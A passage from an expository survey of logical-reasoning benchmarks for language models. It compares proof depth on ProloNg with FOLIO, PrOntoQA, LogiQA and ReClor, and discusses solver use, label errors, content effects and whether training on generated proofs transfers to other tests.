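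The Qwen3.5 models ran out of output tokens before answering, even at depth 10, where the median program is only about 2,500 tokens long. Their reasoning also grew longer with depth, so their scores partly reflect the output limit. The limit can't explain the failures of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged under 20,000 output tokens at every depth.

### What depth 20 means

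Juran and colleagues ran their own sweep and got very different results for some models. Their 600 problems, written in English, had 1 to 20 mandatory steps, meaning steps that every possible proof must take. The table covers the 407 problems whose conclusion either follows from the premises or contradicts them.

| Model | 1–3 steps | 4–7 steps | 8–12 steps | 13 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
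| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no mistakes, while gpt-oss-120b failed on most problems with eight or more steps, and more reasoning effort barely helped. As on ProloNg, it wrongly answered "neutral", meaning that nothing follows either way. In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the premise it reported as missing was in the text. Because it favored this wrong answer, it could score 0.10, far below the one third expected from guessing. The table leaves out the problems where "neutral" is right, on which the models scored 97% to 99%.

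DeepSeek-V4-Flash's perfect score on proofs of up to 20 steps seems to clash with the ProloNg finding that most models are near chance beyond depth 10. But the two tests count different things. ProloNg's depth is only the length of the longest branch, and the whole proof is far larger. Every symbol in a ProloNg program occurs in exactly one statement of the proof, so the number of symbols is the number of statements a full proof has to establish. These are the medians:

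| Depth | Rules to apply | Statements to establish | Program length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 6 | 23 | 57 | 690 |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 14 | 320 | 755 | 8,319 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

A ProloNg proof of depth 10 applies 95 rules, far more than the hardest problem from Juran and colleagues requires. Their 20-step problems fall between ProloNg's depths 4 and 6 in number of steps, and the models did well at those depths.

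The table also suggests that the models didn't write out complete proofs. At depth 22, an output of 20,000 tokens allows fewer than four tokens per statement, and writing something like `q(o2,o1)` takes more than that. The models must have skipped statements, checked them without writing them down, or stopped early. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 typically started these proofs correctly and then went wrong.

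### Depth against text length

Deeper ProloNg problems are also longer, so a model could fail because of the extra reasoning or because it has to find facts in more text. Al-Negheimish and colleagues first fitted a statistical model that predicts right answers from depth and length, and length accounted for nearly all of the effect. But the two are almost perfectly correlated in the main test (0.97), so the data can't really separate their effects.

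They then generated 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at depths 0 to 10 within each one. They ran the resulting 600 questions on four open models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.6-27B and the two Qwen3.5 models. The table shows the models' average accuracy.

| Depth of the question | Main test, where the program grows with depth | Same program at every depth (about 2,600 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
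| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

A question of depth 0 only requires checking whether a fact is in the program. The models got 99.1% of these right in a program of 133 tokens and 85.5% in one about twenty times as long, so the extra text alone lowered accuracy by about 14 points. Within programs of the same length, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by another 17 points. In the statistical model fitted to these answers, an increase of one standard deviation in length multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.58, and an increase of one standard deviation in depth multiplied them by 0.70.

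This separates depth from the length of the text, but not from the size of the proof. In the same program, a question of depth 8 has more branches to check than one of depth 4, so deeper questions also take more steps in total. Separating depth from proof size would require varying how much the proof branches while keeping its depth the same. The experiment also went only to depth 10 and left out the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

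Two other studies also found that reasoning steps and input length had effects of similar size. For gpt-oss-120b at high effort, Juran and colleagues found that the number of mandatory steps and the number of premises predicted errors about equally well. Among problems with fewer than 15 premises, accuracy fell from 0.58 on those with up to 7 steps to 0.17 on those with 13 or more. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) covers a wider range of long-document tasks. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a loss of 1.60 points for reasoning depth, 1.66 for text length and 2.14 for the amount of evidence needed for an answer.

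### Sudden or steady

Zhang and colleagues argue that models' logical reasoning collapses suddenly, like water freezing at a certain temperature. They scored each problem's complexity by counting its logical words (such as "and", "or", "not", "if" and "all"), weighted by type, then adding the number of hops and taking the square root. They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek families. Accuracy held steady over some ranges of the score, dropped sharply in one or two places, and ended near chance, which was one third. A chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at nearly every level, but the collapse began at the same score.

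The score correlated only moderately with accuracy (−0.40), and the number of hops alone correlated almost as strongly (−0.37), so the logical words added little predictive power.

A sharp drop on a chart also doesn't require a sudden loss of ability. Small steady error rates compound, and the drop looks abrupt when each move along the axis multiplies the amount of work. ProloNg's axis works this way, since two more levels of depth increase the number of rules by between a third and a factor of three. As a rough check, suppose a model applies each rule correctly 99% of the time and answers "unprovable" whenever it goes wrong. If a proof has n rules, it gets 0.99ⁿ of the provable questions right and all the unprovable ones, for an accuracy of (1 + 0.99ⁿ)/2. This is how it compares with the average of the four open models in the main test:

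| Depth | Rules to apply | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 23 | 90% | 90% |
| 8 | 51 | 80% | 84% |
| 10 | 95 | 69% | 70% |

The prediction for depth 12 is 57%, close to chance. The fit shows that one error per hundred rules is enough to produce a sharp drop similar to the one after depth 10. It doesn't prove that the models work this way, because it averages over four different models and ignores the answers that ran out of tokens. By the same formula, GPT-5.5's 67% at depth 20 corresponds to about one error per 1,700 rules.

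The square root in the complexity score has a similar effect, since it compresses the upper end of the scale and makes a decline there look steeper. But a steady error rate wouldn't produce a second plateau and then a second drop, so if those aren't just noise, they have another cause.

Islam and colleagues found the sharpest drop in accuracy when they added a premise that contradicts a statement partway along a five-step chain, rather than when they made chains longer. They counted only "Indeterminate" as correct. The seven chat models scored almost zero, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. However, the prompt didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict, and in classical logic contradictory premises entail every statement, so "True" is a defensible answer. As Islam and colleagues acknowledge, the low scores may partly reflect how the models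 understood the instructions.

### Newer models

No published test of increasing proof depth appears to cover models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both from April 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tests elementary tasks, in families of four closely related prompts, and includes later models such as Gemini 4 Carbon. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. The chance of getting all four variants right on four attempts each, sixteen answers in total, averaged 85.8%. Only two of the 136 families test multi-step logic, and the test includes only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results are weak evidence about long deductions.

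Newer models may well do much better on ProloNg. If a model made a tenth as many errors per rule as estimated for GPT-5.5, it would score about 93% at depth 22 by the formula above. The generator can make deeper programs, but from depth 10 to depth 22, every two added levels multiplied the length by about 1.7. At that rate, a program would fill a context window of a million tokens, the largest among the models tested, at around depth 32.

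### When the model can run a solver

In the tests above, the model does the deduction itself. McGinness and Baumgartner also tested three small models, Phi-4, Gemma 3 12B and Falcon3 10B, that only translated the problems, leaving the deduction to the solver Z3. Each model rewrote a PrOntoQA problem as a list of facts, rules and one question in a fixed format, which a parser converted into input for Z3. Z3 tests whether a statement follows from the premises by checking whether the premises can all be true while the statement is false.

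They ran this check on both the question and its negation. In PrOntoQA exactly one of the two follows, so if Z3 gave the same result for both, the translation had to be wrong, and the model could try to repair it. The small models scored 98.3% to 100%, matching o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while using between a sixth and a third of the computation that DeepSeek-R1 used with the plain prompt. When the researchers replaced PrOntoQA's usual names with new ones, Falcon fell from 99.7% to 93%, and the other two scored about as well as before.

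When a solver does the deduction, the test measures how well the model translates the problem into formal logic. PrOntoQA is a poor test of translation too, because its few sentence patterns are easy to translate. Canoğlu and Qara had their five models translate whole problems for Prover9, an automatic theorem prover. The models averaged 100% on PrOntoQA and 97.2% on ProofWriter, but 77.5% on FOLIO, which people wrote, and 71.5% on the hard problems of ProverQA. Prover9's deductions are exact, so the lower scores come from translation, where one wrong sentence can make the answer wrong.

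ProloNg problems are already written as programs, so a model that can run code doesn't need to translate them and only has to pass them to an interpreter. If it had to retype the largest programs, that alone would use about 62,000 tokens, nearly the whole output limit of most of the models. Anyone testing whether a model can carry out a long deduction therefore has to withhold the interpreter and say so.

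A solver can also take over partway through a proof. In Canoğlu and Qara's method, the model writes a proof step by step, and Prover9 checks each step and keeps only those it can prove. If the model answers "uncertain", Prover9 tries to finish the proof from the premises and the steps it kept. This is meant to address the same failure as the drift toward "unprovable". On ProverQA, where "uncertain" is the correct answer to a third of the problems, the models gave it 47.4% of the time. Letting Prover9 finish raised their accuracy from 65.0% to 78.8%. Over the four tests, it corrected 326 answers and made 19 correct answers wrong.

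## Comparing the scores with tests in natural language

With a short chain of thought, the five models that Canoğlu and Qara tested averaged 99.5% on PrOntoQA but only 80.9% on FOLIO, a test that people wrote. Everyday wording may make deduction harder, and FOLIO also requires kinds of deduction that PrOntoQA leaves out. Some of FOLIO's answers are wrong, which may explain part of the gap.

### How people wrote FOLIO

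In *FOLIO*, Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) test logical reasoning in sentences about real subjects. Computer science students and researchers wrote 487 short sets of premises, called stories, and about 1,430 conclusions, each labeled True, False or Unknown. They also translated every sentence into first-order logic, which has symbols for "all" and "some" as well as "and", "or", "not" and "if". An inference engine then checked the labels against the formulas. The work took 980 hours.

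One of the stories, slightly shortened, goes like this:

- There are six types of wild turkey: Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande and Ocellated.
- Tom is a wild turkey.
- Tom is not an Eastern, Osceola or Gould's wild turkey.
- Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande wild turkey.

"Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is True, because the premises rule out the other five types. "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is False, and one premise is enough to show it. "Joey is a wild turkey" is Unknown, because no premise mentions Joey. PrOntoQA couldn't include the question about Ocellated turkeys, because its premises never contain "or".

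The writers started 304 of the stories from a random Wikipedia page. They started the other 183 from templates that chain several syllogisms (arguments with two premises and one conclusion) and filled in real-life content. Conclusions in the template stories mostly need five to eight premises, compared with one to five in the Wikipedia stories. The best public model at the time got 53.1% of the template stories' conclusions right.

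FOLIO has a vocabulary of 4,351 words, while RuleTaker has 101. They differ much less in logical variety, with 76 distinct sentence structures in FOLIO and 48 in RuleTaker. So human writers mostly added variety in words and topics, and only some in logic.

Writing about real subjects also causes problems. Schoelkopf and colleagues found factual errors, bias or stereotypes in 39.2% of the first drafts and had to rewrite those drafts. The writers also left out common knowledge, such as that a place inside a city is also inside the city's country. A solver works only from the formulas, so the reviewers added the missing knowledge as premises.

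Saparov and He gave reasons for not using FOLIO when they built PrOntoQA. FOLIO has no proofs that a program can easily parse, so researchers can score only the label. They also cannot choose the rules of deduction, or whether the content is true, false or invented.

### Exam questions

*LogiQA* and *ReClor*, both from 2020, are further from formal logic. *LogiQA* has 8,678 questions from China's civil service examination, chosen from 13,918 because they made sense on their own. Five professional English speakers translated them. *ReClor* has 6,138 questions, 91% of them from past papers of the LSAT and GMAT, the entrance exams for American law and business schools.

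These exams test everyday argument as well as deduction. A question in their style might say that a shop's sales rose after it changed its sign, so the new sign must have caused the rise, and ask which of four facts would most weaken this argument. The right answer might be that the shop's only competitor closed the same week. That fact weakens the argument more than the other three do, but it doesn't entail that the sign had no effect, so a theorem prover would not help in choosing it. ReClor's test questions fall into 17 types.

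This is useful for measuring how well a model handles arguments, but a wrong answer is hard to interpret because the model may have misread the passage, lacked background knowledge, or made a bad deduction. Schoelkopf and colleagues object to both tests because neither measures logical reasoning separately from other kinds. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that LogiQA also comes without worked reasoning, so there are no steps to check.

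Questions written by people can also contain shortcuts. According to *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text* (2021), some of ReClor's questions can be answered from the four options alone. ReClor therefore puts these test questions in an easy set and the rest in a hard set, so the score on the hard set is the better one to quote.

### Checking FOLIO's answers

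Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked FOLIO's validation split by hand. Two reviewers trained in logic each went through half of it and then checked the other's half. They found wrong formulas in 117 of the 275 entries (42.5%). In 29 of these, the notation was broken, for example by a missing bracket. The other 88 had well-formed formulas that didn't match the meaning of the English sentence. Some had the wrong scope for "all", and others left out part of its meaning.

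A wrong formula doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, because people can get the answer from the English. The reviewers corrected 17 answers, or 8.4%, but a solver using the original formulas got a different answer from the given one 18% of the time. It is surprising that so many mismatches remained, because Schoelkopf and colleagues had also checked their answers with a solver. Such a check only compares the answers with the formulas, so even a perfect one wouldn't show whether the formulas match the English.

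Because 8.4% of the answers are wrong, a model that reasoned perfectly would score about 92%. The best result in Canoğlu and Qara's experiments on FOLIO, from a model working with a theorem prover, was 89%. If their 182 problems had the original answers and the usual share of errors, a perfect model would have scored only about 3 points higher.

The effect was larger when models had to translate sentences into formulas. Brunello and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it was equivalent to the reference formula. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored 50.9% against the original formulas and 74.2% against the corrected ones, so nearly half of its apparent mistakes disappeared. Some of the improvement may come from the list of symbols given to the model, which the reviewers had also corrected.

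People may be able to repair such a test without checking every formula again. Gemma wrongly rejected only about 3% of FOLIO's correct formulas, so people can concentrate on the formulas that it rejects. Brunello and colleagues estimate that reviewing fewer than 20% of the formulas would bring the share of correct ones to 90%. To repair PrOntoQA, its maker would only have to fix the program and run it again.

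Answers in the corrected version of FOLIO depend on most of the premises, a strength that many generated tests lack. Juran and colleagues found that an answer depends on 4.1 of the 6.6 premises on average, and that 93% of the problems have only one smallest set of premises that gives the answer. In ProofWriter, most of the facts are never used. People seem to write premises because they have a use for them. Because most of its premises are needed, FOLIO is a weak test of whether a model can find the relevant facts among many irrelevant ones. The study also doesn't measure how many steps FOLIO requires, because its rules of inference don't cover some of FOLIO's logic.

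### Two standards for a right answer

The two reviewers judged 17.8% of FOLIO's entries ambiguous, meaning that a sentence has at least two reasonable translations that are not equivalent. Before discussing their judgements, they disagreed about ambiguity in 10.2% of cases, so the amount of ambiguity is partly a matter of opinion.

The answer to the turkey story depends on a choice of this kind. "There are six types of wild turkey" doesn't strictly mean that every wild turkey belongs to one of them, since Tom could be a cross between two. On that reading, whether Tom is an Ocellated turkey is Unknown. FOLIO's formula puts every wild turkey in one of the six types, which is how most people would understand the sentence, so its answer is True.

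In the following examples, a strict logician and an ordinary reader would probably give different answers:

| Premises | Statement | Strict entailment | Ordinary reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's office is in Leeds. Leeds is in England. | Ann's office is in England. | Unknown | True |
| Ben has two children. | Ben does not have three children. | Unknown | True |
| If Cara finishes her homework, she may watch a film. Cara has not finished it. | Cara may not watch a film. | Unknown | True |
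| Every dog is a cat. Rex is a dog. | Rex is a cat. | True | False |

In the Leeds example, the reader supplies a fact about places. In the example with Ben and Cara, the reader assumes the speaker has said everything relevant. A parent who lets Cara watch the film anyway hasn't broken the rule as stated, but Cara would be surprised. In the Rex example, the reader rejects a premise based on knowledge of the world.

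Either standard can be appropriate. Someone who asks a chatbot where Ann works wants to hear "England", while someone checking a contract may care about what the text strictly says. A test has to use one of them and make clear which. If the prompt asks for strict logic but the answer key follows the ordinary reading, a model that reasons strictly loses marks. FOLIO dealt with this by adding the missing knowledge as premises. Brunello and colleagues tagged the remaining conclusions that need unstated knowledge, so that researchers can score them separately. The question hardly comes up in PrOntoQA problems with invented categories, because nobody has background knowledge about categories such as wumpuses.

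### Familiar and unfamiliar content

InstructGPT scored highest on PrOntoQA when the categories were real and correctly arranged. Its scores with scrambled categories ("All mammals are cats") were only slightly lower than with invented ones. So its knowledge helped a lot when it matched the premises and did little harm when it contradicted them.

People's reasoning also depends on content, and the classic demonstration is the Wason selection task. In one version, each card has a number on one side and a letter on the other, and the rule is that a card with an odd number has a vowel on its other side. Four cards show 3, 8, A and K, and people have to choose which ones to turn over to check the rule. The answer is 3 and K, because an odd number behind the K would break the rule. Only 10% to 20% of people get this right. When a rule with the same logic says that anyone drinking beer must be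 at least 21, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, more than 70% correctly choose beer and 16.

Lampinen and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal version 2024) found a similar effect in language models. *Evaluating the Deductive Competence of Large Language Models* (Seals and Shalin, 2023) summarises the results for one of them, DeepMind's Chinchilla. It got 50% of the Wason problems with realistic rules right and scored at chance on those with unrealistic rules. Five solved examples improved its score on the realistic problems somewhat, but its score on the unrealistic ones stayed low.

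Seals and Shalin then tested which feature of realistic rules helps. They wrote 325 new problems, added 25 from the earlier study, and gave them to four open models with about seven billion parameters. Like people, the models did better on social rules than on other realistic rules, but they solved only about 30% of the problems with social rules, compared with 70% for people. Choosing two of the four cards at random succeeds one time in six. Whether the rule was familiar from real life made no detectable difference.

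These findings are about models from 2022 and 2023. In 2025, McGinness and Baumgartner used PrOntoQA problems with scrambled real categories, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved all of them with their best prompts. False premises evidently no longer hinder strong models in proofs of one to three steps, but content may still matter elsewhere. When Zhou and colleagues replaced meaningful names with neutral ones in 2026, the answers changed in about a third of the pairs, though some of those changes probably came from mismatches between the English and the formulas.

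### Changing the words and keeping the logic

Changing words like "something" to "everything" in FLD×2 problems raised two models' accuracy by 5 and 7 points, though neither gain was firmly established. One original sentence, "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed", is supposed to mean that everything shadowed is unplanned. The models often replied that the text doesn't state this about every shadowed thing, which is a reasonable objection on an ordinary reading.

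Juran and colleagues also found that replies to unchanged prompts differed by about as much from day to day, so they compared only replies from the same day. A difference of a few points between two tests, or two papers, could easily come from something this small.

Renaming had a far bigger effect in Blocksworld, where it cut the scores of pre-o1 models from as much as 62.6% to under 5%. Juran and colleagues conclude that the drop measures the effect of the wording alone. Nothing else about the problems changed, but the wording may matter for more than one reason. Saparov and He point out that a model can learn a good deal about Blocksworld from its training text. New names may confuse a model that is reasoning, or stop it from recalling solutions it has seen.

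A third experiment made generated tests read more like ordinary prose. Generated tests tend to use exactly the same word whenever they mention a category, which people rarely do. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Stable Formal Logic Translators in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that replaces repeated expressions with synonyms, paraphrases or restructured sentences. It discards any sentence whose meaning, as measured by another language model, has moved too far from the original. People rated how well the rewritten problems kept the original meaning and logic, and the average was at least 4.3 out of 5 on every test. The models then translated the problems into logic for a solver. These are GPT-4's scores in percent:

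| Test | Original wording | Varied wording | Varied wording, with a list of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 90.5 | 46.4 | 87.1 |
| ProofWriter | 95.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| ProverQA | 86.8 | 58.2 | 76.7 |
| FOLIO | 73.8 | 44.2 | 68.3 |

GPT-4's usual mistake was to use two symbols for one idea. If a person is called a student in one sentence and a pupil in the next, and the model writes `Student` and `Pupil`, the solver can't connect them and the proof fails. For the scores in the last column, the model kept a list of which expressions share a symbol, and this recovered most of the loss. Only telling the model to be consistent and giving it examples made no significant difference.

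Scores fell the most on PrOntoQA, and with varied wording it was about as hard for GPT-4 as FOLIO. This suggests that much of the original 17-point gap between them came from PrOntoQA's repetitive sentences. But FOLIO was still much harder for DeepSeek-V3, which scored 57% on PrOntoQA and 22% on FOLIO when the wording was varied.

The experiment is weaker evidence about models that reason in text. A solver needs the symbols to match exactly, while a model reading the problem can usually treat "pupil" and "student" as synonyms. The models tested are also fairly old. Strictly, "All students are tired" and "Ann is a pupil" don't entail that Ann is tired unless a premise says that pupils are students. Each synonym therefore adds a small piece of unstated knowledge, although Li and colleagues treat the two versions as logically equivalent. PrOntoQA's invented words, such as "wumpus", have no synonyms,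 so they had to be replaced with real words before the program could vary the problems.

### Whether training on generated problems carries over

If generated problems exercise the same skill that people use on real arguments, a model that trains on them should improve on tests that people wrote. Huang and colleagues tested this in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with their curriculum, up to a lookahead of 48, and compared it with the same model trained without a curriculum. The model trained with the curriculum did better on 11 of 14 other tests, and the difference was statistically significant on eight of those 11.

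Huang and colleagues describe these as natural-language benchmarks, but programs generated the problems in most of them, including ProofWriter, PrOntoQA and RuleTaker. The comparison also changes when it includes two other versions of the model, one with no extra training and one trained only on ordinary instructions. Those instructions also made up 6% of the other models' training data. All figures are percent accuracy without written reasoning.

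| Test | No extra training | Instructions only | Proofs, no curriculum | Proofs, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter, open world | 40.3 | 47.8 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| ProofWriter, closed world | 52.7 | 58.0 | 55.2 | 67.9 |
| PrOntoQA, up to 64 hops | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 57.1 |
| RuleTaker | 67.8 | 70.4 | 58.8 | 60.0 |
| FOLIO | 45.3 | 45.3 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| LogiQA | 39.4 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 42.4 |

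The model improved on ProofWriter by any of these comparisons. On FOLIO, the model trained with a curriculum beat the one trained without it by 4.4 points, but training without a curriculum had made the model worse. The gain over the untrained model was half a point, or one question out of 203. Scores on LogiQA rose by three points, but training on instructions alone raised them slightly more. On RuleTaker, a generated test, the training lowered the scores.

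The skill carried over to some other generated tests but hardly at all to the two tests that people wrote. The experiment used one training run of one small model, which had to answer without writing out any steps, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It gives little support to the claim that training on artificial proofs improves reasoning about ordinary text.

Juran and colleagues got somewhat better results with a wider mixture of problems. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 3,000 examples each, to predict only the label. One training set imitated FLD×2, and the other mixed nine types of problem that their program had certified, including proofs of different lengths. The mixture gave better results on most tests. It did better in all five Qwen settings on FLD×2 and on a test of modal logic (the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly"), and in all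 but the 8-billion-parameter setting on ProverQA. Its advantage was less consistent on FOLIO, but models trained on the mixture did better there than models trained on the published FLD×2, ProverQA or ProofWriter data.

The benefit came from the choice of problem types. Replacing the certified proofs with ordinary generated ones, while keeping the proportions of problem types the same, didn't significantly change accuracy on any test. Variety also mattered in another experiment, where a model trained only on long proofs answered "neutral" to half of the FLD×2 problems that had a definite answer. Including short proofs prevented this.

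Training on the mixture also led the models to apply the closed-world assumption to ordinary text, where it doesn't belong. Some of the mixture's modal problems describe a few possible situations, list every fact about each, and ask whether a statement holds in one of them. Because each list is complete, anything missing from it is false. After training on these problems, the models began to answer FOLIO questions the same way, labeling statements as contradicted by the premises when the premises didn't settle them.

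Juran and colleagues fixed this by hiding some of the facts in the training problems, so that the right answer was sometimes "neutral". They confirmed with new training runs that the habit went away and the other gains remained. The habit was unintended, and no test that shares the assumption would have revealed it. FOLIO did because its stories leave some questions open. Another fault remained with every mixture they tried. When they removed a premise that the proof needs, the models still tended to say that the conclusion followed.

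### A clean measure or an artificial task

Arkoudas and Batzoglou argue for abstract problems using psychologists' distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about something new, and crystallised intelligence, what a person has already learned. They argue that models have read so much that most tests let them use learned knowledge in place of reasoning, and that problems without real content reduce this. Their example is OpenAI's o4-mini, which got 99.5% on a 2025 mathematics competition, slightly more than o3. On one of their own harder proof-writing tasks, which uses only symbols, o4-mini got 6% and o3 got 22%. They say this fits the experience of users who find that high benchmark scores don't always mean good performance in practice.

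The example shows that the competition score did not reflect a large difference between the two models. That difference may come from skill at writing proofs in an unfamiliar notation rather than from reasoning. The example is less relevant to PrOntoQA, because strong models now all score close to 100% on that test.

A better argument for PrOntoQA is that it can identify a model that lacks a basic skill. Of the five models Canoğlu and Qara tested, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed any PrOntoQA problems when asked for the label alone, and it also came last on the other three tests. On FOLIO it got 67%, while the others got between 79% and 85%. This would be expected if reasoning about ordinary text depended partly on applying simple rules, although it is only one model. PrOntoQA couldn't have predicted the differences among the other four on FOLIO, because their label-only PrOntoQA scores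 were all perfect.

Critics of artificial tests can point out that GPT-4's score on PrOntoQA fell by almost half when the sentences stopped repeating the same words, and that real documents don't repeat words that way. They can also cite Huang and colleagues' results, in which the gains were mostly limited to generated tests.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *LLM-Driven Multi-Turn Task-Oriented Dialogue Synthesis for Realistic Reasoning*, argue that many reasoning tests are too simple and abstract, and leave out what makes practical problems hard, such as business rules, information from several sources, and facts that a conversation only implies. In their test, one language model plays a customer with a goal and a history, and another plays an assistant. The test includes questions that a reader can only answer by reasoning from their conversation, and people check the answers. Zhu and Yang report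 that current models still have a lot of room to improve on this test.

A low score shows that a test is hard, but not that it is closer to real use or that abstract tests fail to predict how a model will do in real use. The conversations are also synthetic, written by language models. ProverQA's results are a reason not to judge a test by who or what wrote it. Programs and language models produced its problems, yet with a chain of thought the five models averaged 65.0% on its hard ones, compared with 80.9% on the stories that people spent 980 hours writing.
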